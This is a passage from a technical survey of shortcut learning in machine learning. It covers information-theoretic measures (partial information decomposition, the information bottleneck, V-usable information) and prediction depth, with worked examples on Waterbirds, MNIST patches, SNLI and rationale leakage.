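The balanced version of Dominoes 2.0 is also puzzling. With equal numbers in all four groups, the digit carries no information about the label, so by the paper's theorem its unique information should be zero, but the estimate is 0.246. Either the groups were not balanced or the estimator was far off.

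### What the compression discards

The positive value on unbalanced Waterbirds also needs an explanation, because the running example suggests it should be near zero. The sums in the table suggest that the estimator is the cause. For the unbalanced data, the bird's unique part and the redundant part add up to 0.006 bits of information about the label. The label's entropy in the standard training set is 0.78 bits, and a clearly visible bird should supply almost all of it. The bird clusters therefore retain less than 1% of the bird's information about the label.

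Compression preserves a much larger share of the background's information about the label. The group counts of the standard training set imply that the type of background carries 0.54 bits of this information, and the estimator gives 0.173 bits, about a third of that.

Halder and colleagues prove that adding core features cannot raise the shortcut's unique information, so discarding them cannot lower it. Discarding features of the background, which is the shortcut here, cannot raise it. If the true value is zero, a positive estimate could therefore come from compressing the bird but not from compressing the background. An autoencoder is likely to lose information about the bird, because it groups pictures by whatever helps to reconstruct them. Colour, size and pose help a great deal, but the shape of a bill helps little because it covers only a few pixels.

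Wrong labels could give the background some real unique information. Waterbirds contains labelling errors, and its backgrounds follow the recorded labels, so a background may indicate the recorded label even when that label is wrong for the bird. But in the running example, at least one label in twenty would have to be wrong, at random, for the background to add 0.167 bits to the information the bird provides.

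The balanced data provide a check that doesn't depend on the true value being zero. A network with 86.6% accuracy on its worst group is right at least that often for both classes, which requires at least 0.43 bits of information about a balanced label. The backgrounds carry no label information in balanced data, so it has to come from the birds. The estimates are only 0.012 bits for the birds and 0.035 for the whole image, so the clusters are missing most of the label information that ResNet-50 used.

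The estimates may still be useful as a rough sign of availability, since a cue that survives compression by an autoencoder may also be easier for a classifier to learn. But they would then depend on both the data and the autoencoder, while the theorems describe a property of the dataset alone. The autoencoder is also a poor substitute for ResNet-50, which can evidently extract far more from the birds. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the dataset can greatly affect the estimates, and that it isn't always clear which features are core and which are shortcuts.

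### The revised measure

In a later, retitled version of the work, *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) examine several candidate measures, using examples and counterexamples to show what each captures and misses. They then use the decomposition to construct a new measure of spuriousness and report it alongside the unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Their tests now cover six benchmark datasets, and they find that the new measure agrees with worst-group accuracy and other results obtained after training.

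The revised paper also makes more use of the whole decomposition. The four parts help to anticipate whether the best possible classifier for a dataset needs the core feature, needs the shortcut, can use either or needs both together. They also describe the running example better than a single score of zero does. Either cue can supply the 0.714 redundant bits, and the best classifier needs the bird for the other 0.286.

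Redundancy remains a problem for any measure built only from these four parts. If the background agreed with the label in every image, the whole bit would be redundant and the other parts would be zero, so swapping the two cues would change none of the four numbers. This happens in the stars and moons example of Geirhos and colleagues, where shape and location both determined the label in training. The network learned location, but such a measure gives the same score whichever cue the designers call the shortcut.

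## Shortcuts and compressed representations

When two cues are fully redundant, the probabilities in the data don't determine which one a network learns, but compression might. A network converts each image into a set of internal numbers, called a representation, and a shortcut might let it classify the image while retaining fewer bits about it. Testing this idea requires a definition of the best compressed representation and a way to measure what a real network retains. Researchers largely agree on the definition but have disputed the measurements since 2017.

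### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to summarise one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. For a classifier with input X and label Y, the method looks for the representation Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits Z retains about the input, and I(Z;Y) is the number of bits Z contains about the label. The constant β sets how many bits about the input are worth retaining for one bit about the label. The first term depends on how much the network retains about each image, whereas description length measures the size of the network itself.

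A representation Z is *sufficient* if it retains all the information that the input X has about the label Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is *minimal sufficient* if no other sufficient representation retains fewer bits about the input. In Waterbirds, a representation that records the type of bird, its pose and the colour of the water may be sufficient, but it isn't minimal, because pose and water colour add nothing about the label once the type is known. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) describes the bottleneck as a relaxed version of this ideal, in which the representation may include random noise and may give up some information about the label to retain fewer bits about the input.

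### Bird and background under the bottleneck

Suppose that an image in the running example consists only of the two cues, so that each cue is worth 1 bit to store. The possible representations then compare as follows:

| What Z keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Score at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 1 | 0.714 | −0.43 |
| Bird | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 1.286 | 1 | −0.71 |

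Lower scores are better, and keeping the bird scores lower than keeping the background at every positive β, because both take the same number of bits and the bird predicts the label better. When β is below 1, keeping nothing scores lower still. Keeping both cues is wasteful, since the background adds 0.286 bits to the representation but no further information about the label.

The background is an inefficient choice for a learner that needs only 0.714 bits about the label. Keeping it retains a full bit about the input, of which 0.286 bits describe variation unrelated to the label. The learner could instead keep the type of bird and reverse it at random in 5% of images, which would provide the same 0.714 bits about the label while retaining only 0.714 bits about the input.

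If the background agreed with the label in every image, both cues would take 1 bit to encode and supply 1 bit about the label, so their scores would be equal at every β. The background can score higher only if it predicts the label better, as it does for the blurred photographs in the previous section. The ideal bottleneck therefore favours the more predictive cue, and compression by itself gives the shortcut no advantage. The objective also does not account for deployment conditions, so some methods also require predictions to hold across several training environments.

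The bottleneck also does not account for availability, because it is built on mutual information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge this problem and propose adding a little noise, which makes the label less certain near the class boundary, so that its probabilities reflect the boundary's shape. In the running example, however, the label is certain, so any compression advantage of a less predictive shortcut must come from how a real network trains on a finite dataset.

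### Patches on even digits

Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, claim that networks compress more when a shortcut is available. They propose tracking I(X;Z) during training to find when a network begins to rely on one. This measure needs no knowledge of the task, unlike ordinary tools for explaining a network's decisions, which require someone to recognise that a highlighted region is a shortcut.

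To get a finite and computable I(X;Z), they used a method from Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019), in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*. The method considers infinitely many networks, each infinitely wide, that start from different random weights and train on the same data. For any one image, the outputs of these networks form a bell curve whose centre and width can be calculated exactly at each moment of training. Z is the output of a network drawn at random from this collection. For a batch of N images, with zᵢ an output for image xᵢ, an upper bound on I(X;Z) is the average over the batch of

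log [ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / average of p(zᵢ|xⱼ) over the other images xⱼ ].

The ratio is large when an output is much more likely for the image that produced it than for other images, which means the output nearly identifies the image. If different images produce similar outputs, the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero.

In the main experiment, a network learns to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Adnan and colleagues added a small white patch to one corner of every even digit in the training set. The estimate of I(X;Z) rose at first and then fell sharply. After it began to fall, the loss on test digits without patches began to rise. A network trained without patches fitted its training labels about as well but had a far lower loss on those test digits. A map of the pixels that most affected the output confirmed that the network trained with patches relied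 mainly on the patch.

Adnan and colleagues then put the patch on between 50% and 100% of the even digits and on none of the odd ones. If odd and even digits are equally common, the information divides like this:

| Even digits with a patch | Supplied by the patch (bits) | Left for the digit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.311 | 0.689 |
| 80% | 0.610 | 0.390 |
| 90% | 0.758 | 0.242 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

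I(X;Z) settled at lower values in datasets where more of the even digits had the patch. In an ideal bottleneck it would not change, because whether the digit is odd or even is a minimal sufficient representation in all these datasets and always contains 1 bit. The measured decline is therefore evidence about training rather than about the best trade-off between compression and prediction.

I(X;Z) fell steeply only with the perfect patch. It fell much less when some even digits lacked the patch, probably because the network still had to recognise those digits by their shape. This limits the measure's value as a warning, since many real shortcuts are imperfect. A patch on 90% of even digits leaves 0.242 bits to learn, close to the 0.286 bits that the background leaves in the running example. Adnan and colleagues speculate that a network trained with an imperfect patch recovers some, but never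 all, of the ability to generalise that it lost when it found the shortcut.

Another experiment tested a more natural shortcut, hair colour, using photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In the selected photographs, everyone tagged as male had black hair and everyone tagged as female had blonde hair. The network had to predict the tag. I(X;Z) settled at a lower value on these photographs than on data without the shortcut, where it rose throughout training. But selecting by hair colour also makes the photographs within each class more alike, so part of the difference may come from less varied images rather than from the network ignoring more of their content. The MNIST experiment avoids this problem because the patches leave the variety of the digits unchanged.

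### Why the estimate falls

If a network outputs exactly the right label for every image, its output carries 1 bit of information about the image, whichever cue it uses. Any additional information comes from differences between the outputs for images of the same class. Because handwritten digits vary a great deal and the patch always looks the same, a network that relies on the patch can reach nearly identical outputs within each class sooner. This may fully explain the lower I(X;Z). If so, the shortcut compresses better because it is highly available, and compression would be an effect of shortcut learning rather than its cause.

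Adnan and colleagues compare the rise and fall of I(X;Z) in the patch experiment with two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in ordinary networks, but they suggest a different mechanism. Those networks first fitted the labels and then spent a long period compressing their representations. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using a small random sample of examples at each step. But the infinite-width formulas describe training on the whole dataset at once, in infinitely small steps, so random sampling can't be what lowers I(X;Z) in the patch experiment.

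Adnan and colleagues also found that when the data contained the patch, the weights followed a straighter path from their starting values to their final ones, and the loss was much flatter around the end point. The straighter path suggests that the shortcut solution was easier to reach, but it doesn't establish that compression was the reason.

The estimate is an upper bound, so it can fall even if the true value doesn't. Adnan and colleagues say that they care about how it changes, not its exact size. The estimate also describes the whole collection of networks, so a low value doesn't show what any one network has discarded. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi found that the collection compressed its input strongly even though each network in it gave a seemingly rich representation.

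A rising test loss doesn't always come with falling information. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi trained infinitely wide networks on artificial data with no planted shortcut and found that the networks overfitted late in training. For one of the two types of network they tried, the networks that retained more information about the input overfitted more. In the patch experiment, by contrast, the test loss rose as the information fell. The direction of the I(X;Z) curve alone therefore doesn't show whether a network is getting worse.

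### Do ordinary networks compress?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby based their account of two training phases on a small task with 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 possible patterns. The labels followed a rule with a little randomness, so the input provided about 0.99 bits of information about the label. They trained 50 networks from different random starting points. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each neuron's range of outputs into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. Information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the data, and information about the input then fell over thousands more. They argued that this compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

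Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also found a case in which compression did harm. When they trained networks on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase substantially reduced the information about the label, as measured over all patterns. They attributed most of the overfitting to this phase. As in the patch experiment, a simpler representation suited the training data but lost information that mattered for other data.

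*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) traced the compression to the networks' activation function, which converts a neuron's total input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, most outputs end up near one of these limits and fall into the two outermost bins, so a neuron whose outputs once filled many bins carries only about 1 bit. The more common ReLU function sets negative values to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so its outputs can keep spreading out. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared.

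They also found that compression and good generalisation could each occur without the other. Networks with linear neurons generalised well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. Tanh networks compressed just as clearly when every update used the full dataset, which is evidence against random sampling of the training data as the cause of compression.

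In one experiment, they gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that didn't. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell, while information about the relevant ones rose strongly. The total, I(X;Z), didn't fall, so measuring it alone would have missed this selection. A network that uses a shortcut might likewise discard the intended cue without changing the total. In the running example, a representation of the bird and a representation of the background both retain 1 bit about the image. Measuring each cue separately would distinguish them, because the bird representation carries 1 bit about the bird and 0.714 about the background, and the figures are reversed for the background representation. But this requires someone to name the cues in advance, which Adnan and colleagues hoped to avoid.

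### When the true value never changes

The dispute over activation functions concealed a more basic problem. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same internal numbers. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that I(X;Z) is therefore infinite if the inputs vary continuously and the activation function, like tanh, never maps two different values to the same output. With such a function and finitely many inputs, almost any setting of the weights gives each input its own representation, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the input. In the task with 4,096 equally likely patterns, it is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. The rises and falls that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted must therefore have come from the bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins small enough, the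 curves flattened out at 12 bits.

Adding random noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and testing, made I(X;Z) a quantity that could change. A small amount of noise barely affected performance on MNIST, so the noisy networks seemed to be reasonable substitutes for ordinary ones. In some of them, I(X;Z) fell when the representations of images from the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. Binned estimates in ordinary networks tracked the same clustering. This explanation also fits the patch experiment, since a cue that looks identical in every image is easy to cluster by.

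Clustering didn't guarantee better generalisation, though. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained one of their noisy tanh networks with a weight constraint that prevented tight clusters. The compression almost vanished, and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%.

Even with noise, I(X;Z) is hard to estimate because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. For one plot, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing an error within 10% of the plot's vertical scale would take 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that adding more didn't change the result.

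### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Defenders of the theory have since made more modest claims. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that limiting I(X;Z) can control how well a network generalises, but is not necessary for doing so. Evidence on the compression phase remains mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study that found compression with ReLU when the input contained both relevant and irrelevant information, and a 2023 study that found both phases in a larger image network.

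*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) replaces I(X;Z) with a measure based on synergy. In the paper's experiments, this measure showed a compression phase with all five activation functions tested, including ReLU, while I(X;Z) did so only with tanh. This doesn't settle whether I(X;Z) itself falls, and the estimates still rely on bins. It also isn't clear that the new measure would help with shortcuts. The paper's basic formula for synergy, before it is reweighted towards correct predictions, gives the same value in the running example, −0.714 bits, for a network that outputs the type of bird and for one that outputs the type of background.

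In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the infinite values by training networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. A layer then has finitely many possible states, and I(X;Z) is the entropy of those states. The estimate is still unreliable for wide layers, because as width grows, each image ends up with its own state and the estimate approaches the logarithm of the number of images. With 10,000 test images, Nothnagel and Geiger put the limit at about ten neurons per layer, which is narrower than the layers in many earlier studies.

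Within that limit, they trained 375 networks on four datasets. In most experiments, I(X;Z) fell by at least a quarter from its peak by the end of training, so compression is common when the quantity is well defined. But networks with more compressed representations didn't consistently generalise better. The relationship varied with the task, the network's design and the strength of the penalty on large weights. In one network trained to recognise the ten MNIST digits, I(X;Z) in a hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests the layer had mostly settled into one state per digit. If each digit had come with its own corner patch, a network that read only the patches could have ended at the same value.

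## Information that a limited learner can use

Mutual information does not depend on availability, so it would stay the same if the bird in each photograph were encrypted. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, trace this defect to Shannon's assumption that the recipient has unlimited computing power. Such a recipient could read messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, from the public key alone, but the encrypted messages would be close to useless to any real classifier.

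*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more ordinary example. If every sentence gets its own number, the numbers have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as a language model's representations do. The data processing inequality implies that no computation on an input can raise its mutual information with the label, even though the layers of a neural network make labels easier to predict.

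### Uncertainty relative to a set of predictors

Xu and colleagues measure uncertainty relative to a set V of predictors that the learner is able to use, which they call a predictive family. V might contain all linear models, or every setting of the weights of one particular network. Each predictor f in V converts an input x into a probability f[x](y) for each label y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the input is the lowest average loss that any of them can approach:

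H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors get a blank input. *Usable information*, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, these formulas give Shannon's entropy and mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. The arrow shows direction, which matters because some functions, including those that modern cryptography depends on, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

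The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which requires that for any probabilities a predictor in the family can output, some predictor in the family outputs those same probabilities for every input. This guarantees that usable information is never negative and that an input unrelated to the label provides none. Ordinary neural networks meet the condition because training can set the weights on an input to zero. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a network whose first layer mixes its inputs with fixed random weights doesn't meet it.

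To estimate the quantity, a researcher trains a model twice, once with the inputs and once with blanks, and takes the difference between the two losses on held-out data. The procedure resembles the one Zhu and colleagues used for task-specific information, but their method treated a weak model's excess loss as an error, whereas here the model family's weakness is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Only a failure to find the family's best predictor counts as an error.

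Too few examples can also distort the estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error from fitting N examples is at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where R measures the flexibility of the family and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. This guarantee is loose. With 10,000 examples, B = 5 nats and 90% confidence, the second term alone is 0.245 nats, more than a third of the entropy of a balanced two-class label.

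For shortcuts, the most useful version is the conditional one that Hewitt and colleagues introduced:

I_V(C→Y|S) = H_V(Y|S) − H_V(Y|S,C).

One model gets the shortcut and the intended cue, and the other gets the shortcut and a constant in place of the cue. The difference between their losses measures how much the intended cue adds beyond the shortcut for this kind of learner.

### One visible digit and a parity of twenty

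Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and each input has 21 binary digits. The first digit equals the label. The other 20 look random, but the number of ones among them is odd when the label is 1 and even when it is 0. The first digit and the parity of the other 20 each carry 1 bit of Shannon information about the label.

Now let V be the logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the digits into a probability. A large enough weight on the first digit brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so that digit has 1 bit of usable information. The other 20 digits have none, even together. A model that uses only these 20 digits, with all weights at zero, gives each label a probability of 50% and has a loss of 1 bit. The slope of its expected loss with respect to the weight on digit xᵢ is proportional to the average of (½ − y)xᵢ, which is zero because a single digit of a 20-digit parity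 is independent of the label. The expected loss is a convex function of the weights, so a point where every slope is zero is a minimum, and no other weights on these digits can bring the loss below 1 bit.

To get a version of the running example, replace the perfect first digit with a shortcut S that agrees with the label 95% of the time and errs at random, and let the 20 digits be the intended cue C. The bits then divide as follows:

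| | All functions | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| S alone | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| C alone | 1 | 0 |
| C once S is known | 0.286 | 0 |
| S once C is known | 0 | 0.714 |

The zero in the third row follows from the same argument about slopes. Each digit of C is independent of the label and the shortcut together, so once the model has the best weight for S, changing the weight on any digit of C does not help. A linear model therefore cannot find the remaining 0.286 bits of the label.

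This fully explains why a linear model would rely on the shortcut, but it doesn't depend on remaining label entropy. The intended cue gives this model no usable information even when there is no shortcut, so the shortcut doesn't make the cue less useful. If S were removed from the data, the model could only guess the label.

Real learners usually fall somewhere between the two columns. Suppose a learner can identify the type of bird correctly in only 80% of the images in the running example, and that within each class its mistakes are unrelated to the background. The bird then provides 0.278 bits of usable information on its own and 0.056 once the background is known. The shortcut therefore removes 80% of the bird's usable information for this learner, compared with 71% for one that recognises every bird. The background provides 0.714 bits on its own and adds 0.492 once the learner has used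 the bird. When the two cues disagree, the learner's best guess is the class that matches the background. The learner's mistakes in identifying birds have the same effect as the blurred photographs in the discussion of unique information, although the photographs here are sharp.

### Scores for single examples

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* breaks the average down into a score for each example, called pointwise V-information:

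PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[blank](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g is the family's best predictor without the input and g′ is its best predictor with it. For a learner that uses only the background, each matching image in the running example scores 1 − 0.074 = 0.926 bits, and each mismatched one scores 1 − 4.32 = −3.32 bits. The weighted average is again 0.714. A negative score means that the learner would have done better on that image by ignoring it.

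Wrong labels also produce negative scores. The paper lists the ten lowest-scoring sentences in a test of grammatical judgement and identifies some as mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical. A negative score alone doesn't show whether a label is wrong or is correct but contradicts a shortcut.

This is a risk for anyone who uses the scores to clean data. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) removed examples with negative scores from a set of 43,000 comparisons between chatbot responses, in which people had marked the less harmful response. They trained the language model Mistral-7B on the remaining examples to prefer the marked responses. The model assigned the marked response a higher probability in 64.6% of unfiltered test comparisons, compared with 60.4% without filtering and 60.7% when they removed the same number of examples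 at random.

The test comparisons came from the same source, though, so a shortcut in the training data would have worked on them too. If the background-only learner scored the images in the running example, this filter would delete exactly the 50 in which bird and background disagree. When Roder and Schweighofer did the same to Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group fell by more than half.

### Testing a dataset for shortcuts

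Zhang and colleagues also use the conditional form to examine datasets before training. The user names a suspicious feature S, and the method estimates five quantities. Each quantity gives two opposite tests, one for whether it is above a tolerance of 0.01 bits and one for whether it is below. The third column below applies the tests to the background in the running example, for a learner that can read both cues. The last column gives the paper's results for the difference in length between paired comments in SHP, a Reddit dataset in which the comment with more upvotes is the preferred one.

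| Quantity | Tests (above / below tolerance) | Background | Length in SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | Viability / unviability | 1 | 0.117 |
| S alone | Applicability / inapplicability | 0.714 | 0.066 |
| Everything except S | Non-exclusivity / exclusivity | 1 | 0.031 |
| Whole input, once S is known | Insufficiency / sufficiency | 0.286 | 0.069 |
| Whole input, once the rest is known | Necessity / redundancy | 0 | 0.073 |

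The length difference alone thus supplies more than half of the information T5-base, a small language model, can use to predict which comment readers preferred. In a set of chatbot responses that paid workers had rated for helpfulness, length supplied 0.037 bits and the text added another 0.079 bits. To estimate the third quantity for SHP, the researchers repeated the shorter comment until it was as long as the other.

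The shortcut also affected models trained on SHP. Zhang and colleagues removed pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000, and trained Mistral-7B on the remaining pairs. Its average response shrank from 108.8 words to 56.6, while its accuracy at picking the preferred comment fell by only 0.11%.

The estimates in the table are not precise enough for a tolerance of 0.01. A model that gets both the text and the equal-length version can ignore the equal-length version, so the two together should supply at least the 0.117 bits that the text supplies alone. But the estimates add up to only 0.031 + 0.073 = 0.104 bits, and the missing 0.013 must be estimation error. The text and the length difference together supply 0.066 + 0.069 = 0.135 bits, more than the text alone. This could also be error, or the model could find it easier to use a stated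 length than to count words, in which case computing the length created usable information.

Two older datasets contain known shortcuts. SNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis and uses the same three labels as MNLI. T5-base could use 0.969 bits from the full pairs and 0.289 from only the words that premise and hypothesis share. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* had already used BERT to analyse the same dataset by class:

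| Input | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both, with words in random order | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Shared words only | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |

These figures are average pointwise scores in bits. The hypothesis alone provides about half as much usable information as the pair, even though the task is to judge how the two sentences relate. Word order hardly matters, although "the dog bit the man" doesn't imply that the man bit the dog. Shared words are most useful for recognising hypotheses that follow from the premise, perhaps because people often wrote these hypotheses by copying part of the premise.

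The other dataset consists of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. BERT could use 0.724 bits from the full tweets and 0.490 from a list of 50 potentially offensive words. When BERT already had a rating of the tweet's sentiment, the listed words still added 0.482 bits, so very little of their value comes from signalling a negative tone. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with DistilGPT2 and found that offensive words provided 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits. The words' share was 68% with BERT and 87% with DistilGPT2. The word lists may have differed, but the words will also look more important if a model extracts less information from the full tweet.

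Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that profanity should help to identify some hate speech, but they are concerned that it supplies nearly all the usable information about the label. The rest of the tweet adds between 0.01 and 0.1 bits, so whether the dataset passes depends on the tolerance they choose. The calculation doesn't show how much of a label a legitimate cue may determine before it becomes a shortcut.

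### Explanations that leak the answer

A language model can write a rationale, a short explanation of its answer to a question. Researchers often grade a rationale by how much it helps a second model predict the answer. A rationale that merely restates the answer scores well on this measure even though it explains nothing, so leaking the answer is an almost perfect shortcut.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, measured the effect on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The dataset includes relevant facts written by people, for example that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride them. The researchers compared four kinds of rationale: these facts, a sentence that gives away the answer, the two combined, and a statement that merges the question and its answer. The first column of results below shows the conditional usable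 information of each rationale given the question, and the others show adjusted scores.

| Rationale | Unadjusted | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Restated answer | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| Facts and restated answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer merged | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |

The unadjusted scores directly measure how a shortcut affects the value of legitimate evidence. The facts score 0.121 on their own, but adding them to the restated answer leaves its score unchanged at 0.673, because the restatement already gives the evaluation model the answer.

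*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) had tried to solve this problem by changing the baseline. Its score measures how much usable information a rationale adds to a vacuous statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh. On a set of commonsense questions, such statements scored quite high on two older measures based on accuracy, but low on REV. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) later used REV to check whether its rationales gave a model new information for rewriting negative thoughts, and found positive scores on all three of its datasets.

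Jiang and colleagues object that the vacuous statement contains the answer. If the evaluation model can extract the answer from it, hardly any uncertainty remains, and even an excellent rationale scores near zero. Similarly, if the background agrees with the label in every image, the bird adds no information about the label once the background is known. Their StrategyQA results fit the objection, since REV scores the restated answer above the human-written facts. The negative score for the facts also suggests estimation error, because the true conditional value cannot be negative.

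RORA tries to remove the leak instead. A very small text classifier first learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and the method marks the words that most influence its predictions. A second model then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. The evaluation model trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on what they have in common. With this treatment, the facts score about the same with or without the restated answer, and both leaking rationales score much lower.

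Jiang and colleagues use a small classifier because they expect it to be too weak to learn the reasoning, so whatever it learns is probably a leak. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but a good rationale can also contain simple evidence. They also report that RORA ranks rationales from four language models in the same order as human judges. The unadjusted score produces the same order, so this agreement isn't evidence for the leak removal in particular.

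### Harmful and benign shortcuts

The dataset tests measure how much a shortcut could help a learner. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) ask in *Beyond Distribution Shift* when a network will use it. They call a spurious feature *harmful* for a model if breaking its link with the label would make the training task harder for that model, and *benign* otherwise. For example, a network might have to sort images of digits into odd and even. If every odd digit comes with a white patch, the patch is harmful because it is easier to detect than the shape of a digit. If every even digit instead comes with a small composite number and every odd one with a prime, the network will ignore these numbers because telling primes from composites is harder than the original task.

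The same feature can be harmful for one model and benign for another. In another of the paper's examples, every even digit has a patch at the bottom left and every odd digit has one at the bottom right. A fully connected network can use the patch's position, but Deep Sets cannot, because it processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position. The patch's position therefore has no usable information for Deep Sets, although it has one bit of Shannon information about the label.

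Murali and colleagues measure difficulty by *prediction depth*, the number of layers a trained network needs to settle on a class for an image. Baldock and colleagues proposed this measure in 2021. At every layer, the method compares the network's representation of the image with its representations of training images and takes a vote among the 29 nearest. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the vote no longer changes. The method leaves the depth undefined if a vote in one of the last three layers is nearly tied, which is common early in training.

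The main experiment uses the Dominoes layout, with a shortcut image above and a core image below. Each half determines the label perfectly in training. The images come from standard collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) and photographs of aeroplanes and cars (CIFAR-10). Murali and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, four times on each combination. They then blanked out the top half to see how well the network did with the core image alone.

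| Shortcut (average depth) | Core image (average depth) | Accuracy from the core image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Characters (5) | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters (5) | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
| Characters with a patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

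Every Shannon quantity is the same in all six rows. Both halves carry the same 1 bit about the label, so the core image adds no information once the shortcut is known. Yet the network did not use the shortcut in three rows and relied on it entirely in two. In this experiment, a perfect shortcut did no harm when it was harder to read than the intended cue.

The last row is less clear. Murali and colleagues attribute the wide spread to the small difference in depth, 1.1 layers compared with 1.7 and 2.8 in the other two rows with an easy shortcut. They argue that when the halves are about equally difficult, the random starting weights influence which one the network learns. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but it rests on four runs of one combination. The depths are also only a rough guide to difficulty for ResNet-18, because they seem to come from a different network, VGG16, trained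 on the full collections, whereas each half in Dominoes shows only two classes.

A test with photographs gave similar results for an imperfect shortcut. In the training images, 90% of cows stood on grass and 90% of birds were on water. ResNet-18 reached 97.2% accuracy in training but only 59.9% when the pairing was reversed. Many images had a prediction depth of one layer. After training on equal numbers of all four combinations, the network scored 80.2% on cows on water and birds on grass, and the prediction depths moved towards later layers.

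Murali and colleagues suggest using early peaks in prediction depth as a warning of shortcuts, since these peaks appeared within the first two passes through the data in all their experiments. One network learned to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Radiologists find this difficult, but the network reached its prediction for many cases in its first few layers, which responded to chest drains and other irrelevant marks. A drain treats a collapsed lung, so it predicts the diagnosis but doesn't help find untreated patients. The network had a 94% chance of scoring a random sick patient above a random healthy one when the sick patient had a drain, and a 74% chance when the sick patient did not.

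The warning works only if someone knows that the task should be hard. For plain handwritten digits, a low prediction depth is normal.

### From prediction depth to usable information

Murali and colleagues connect the two measures with a proposition: if a dataset with a shortcut has a sufficiently lower prediction depth than one without it, it also has more usable information for the network. Their proof considers a network with N layers. Most images with the shortcut settle by layer L, and most images without it settle only after layer K. A share ψ of each dataset may break this pattern. Each layer adds between τ and ε to the information that a nearest-neighbour vote can use, and m is the largest value of −log p(y) among the labels. The proof derives a lower bound for the shortcut dataset and an upper bound for the other, and comparing them gives the result if

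(K − L)τ > (N − K)ε + ψm.

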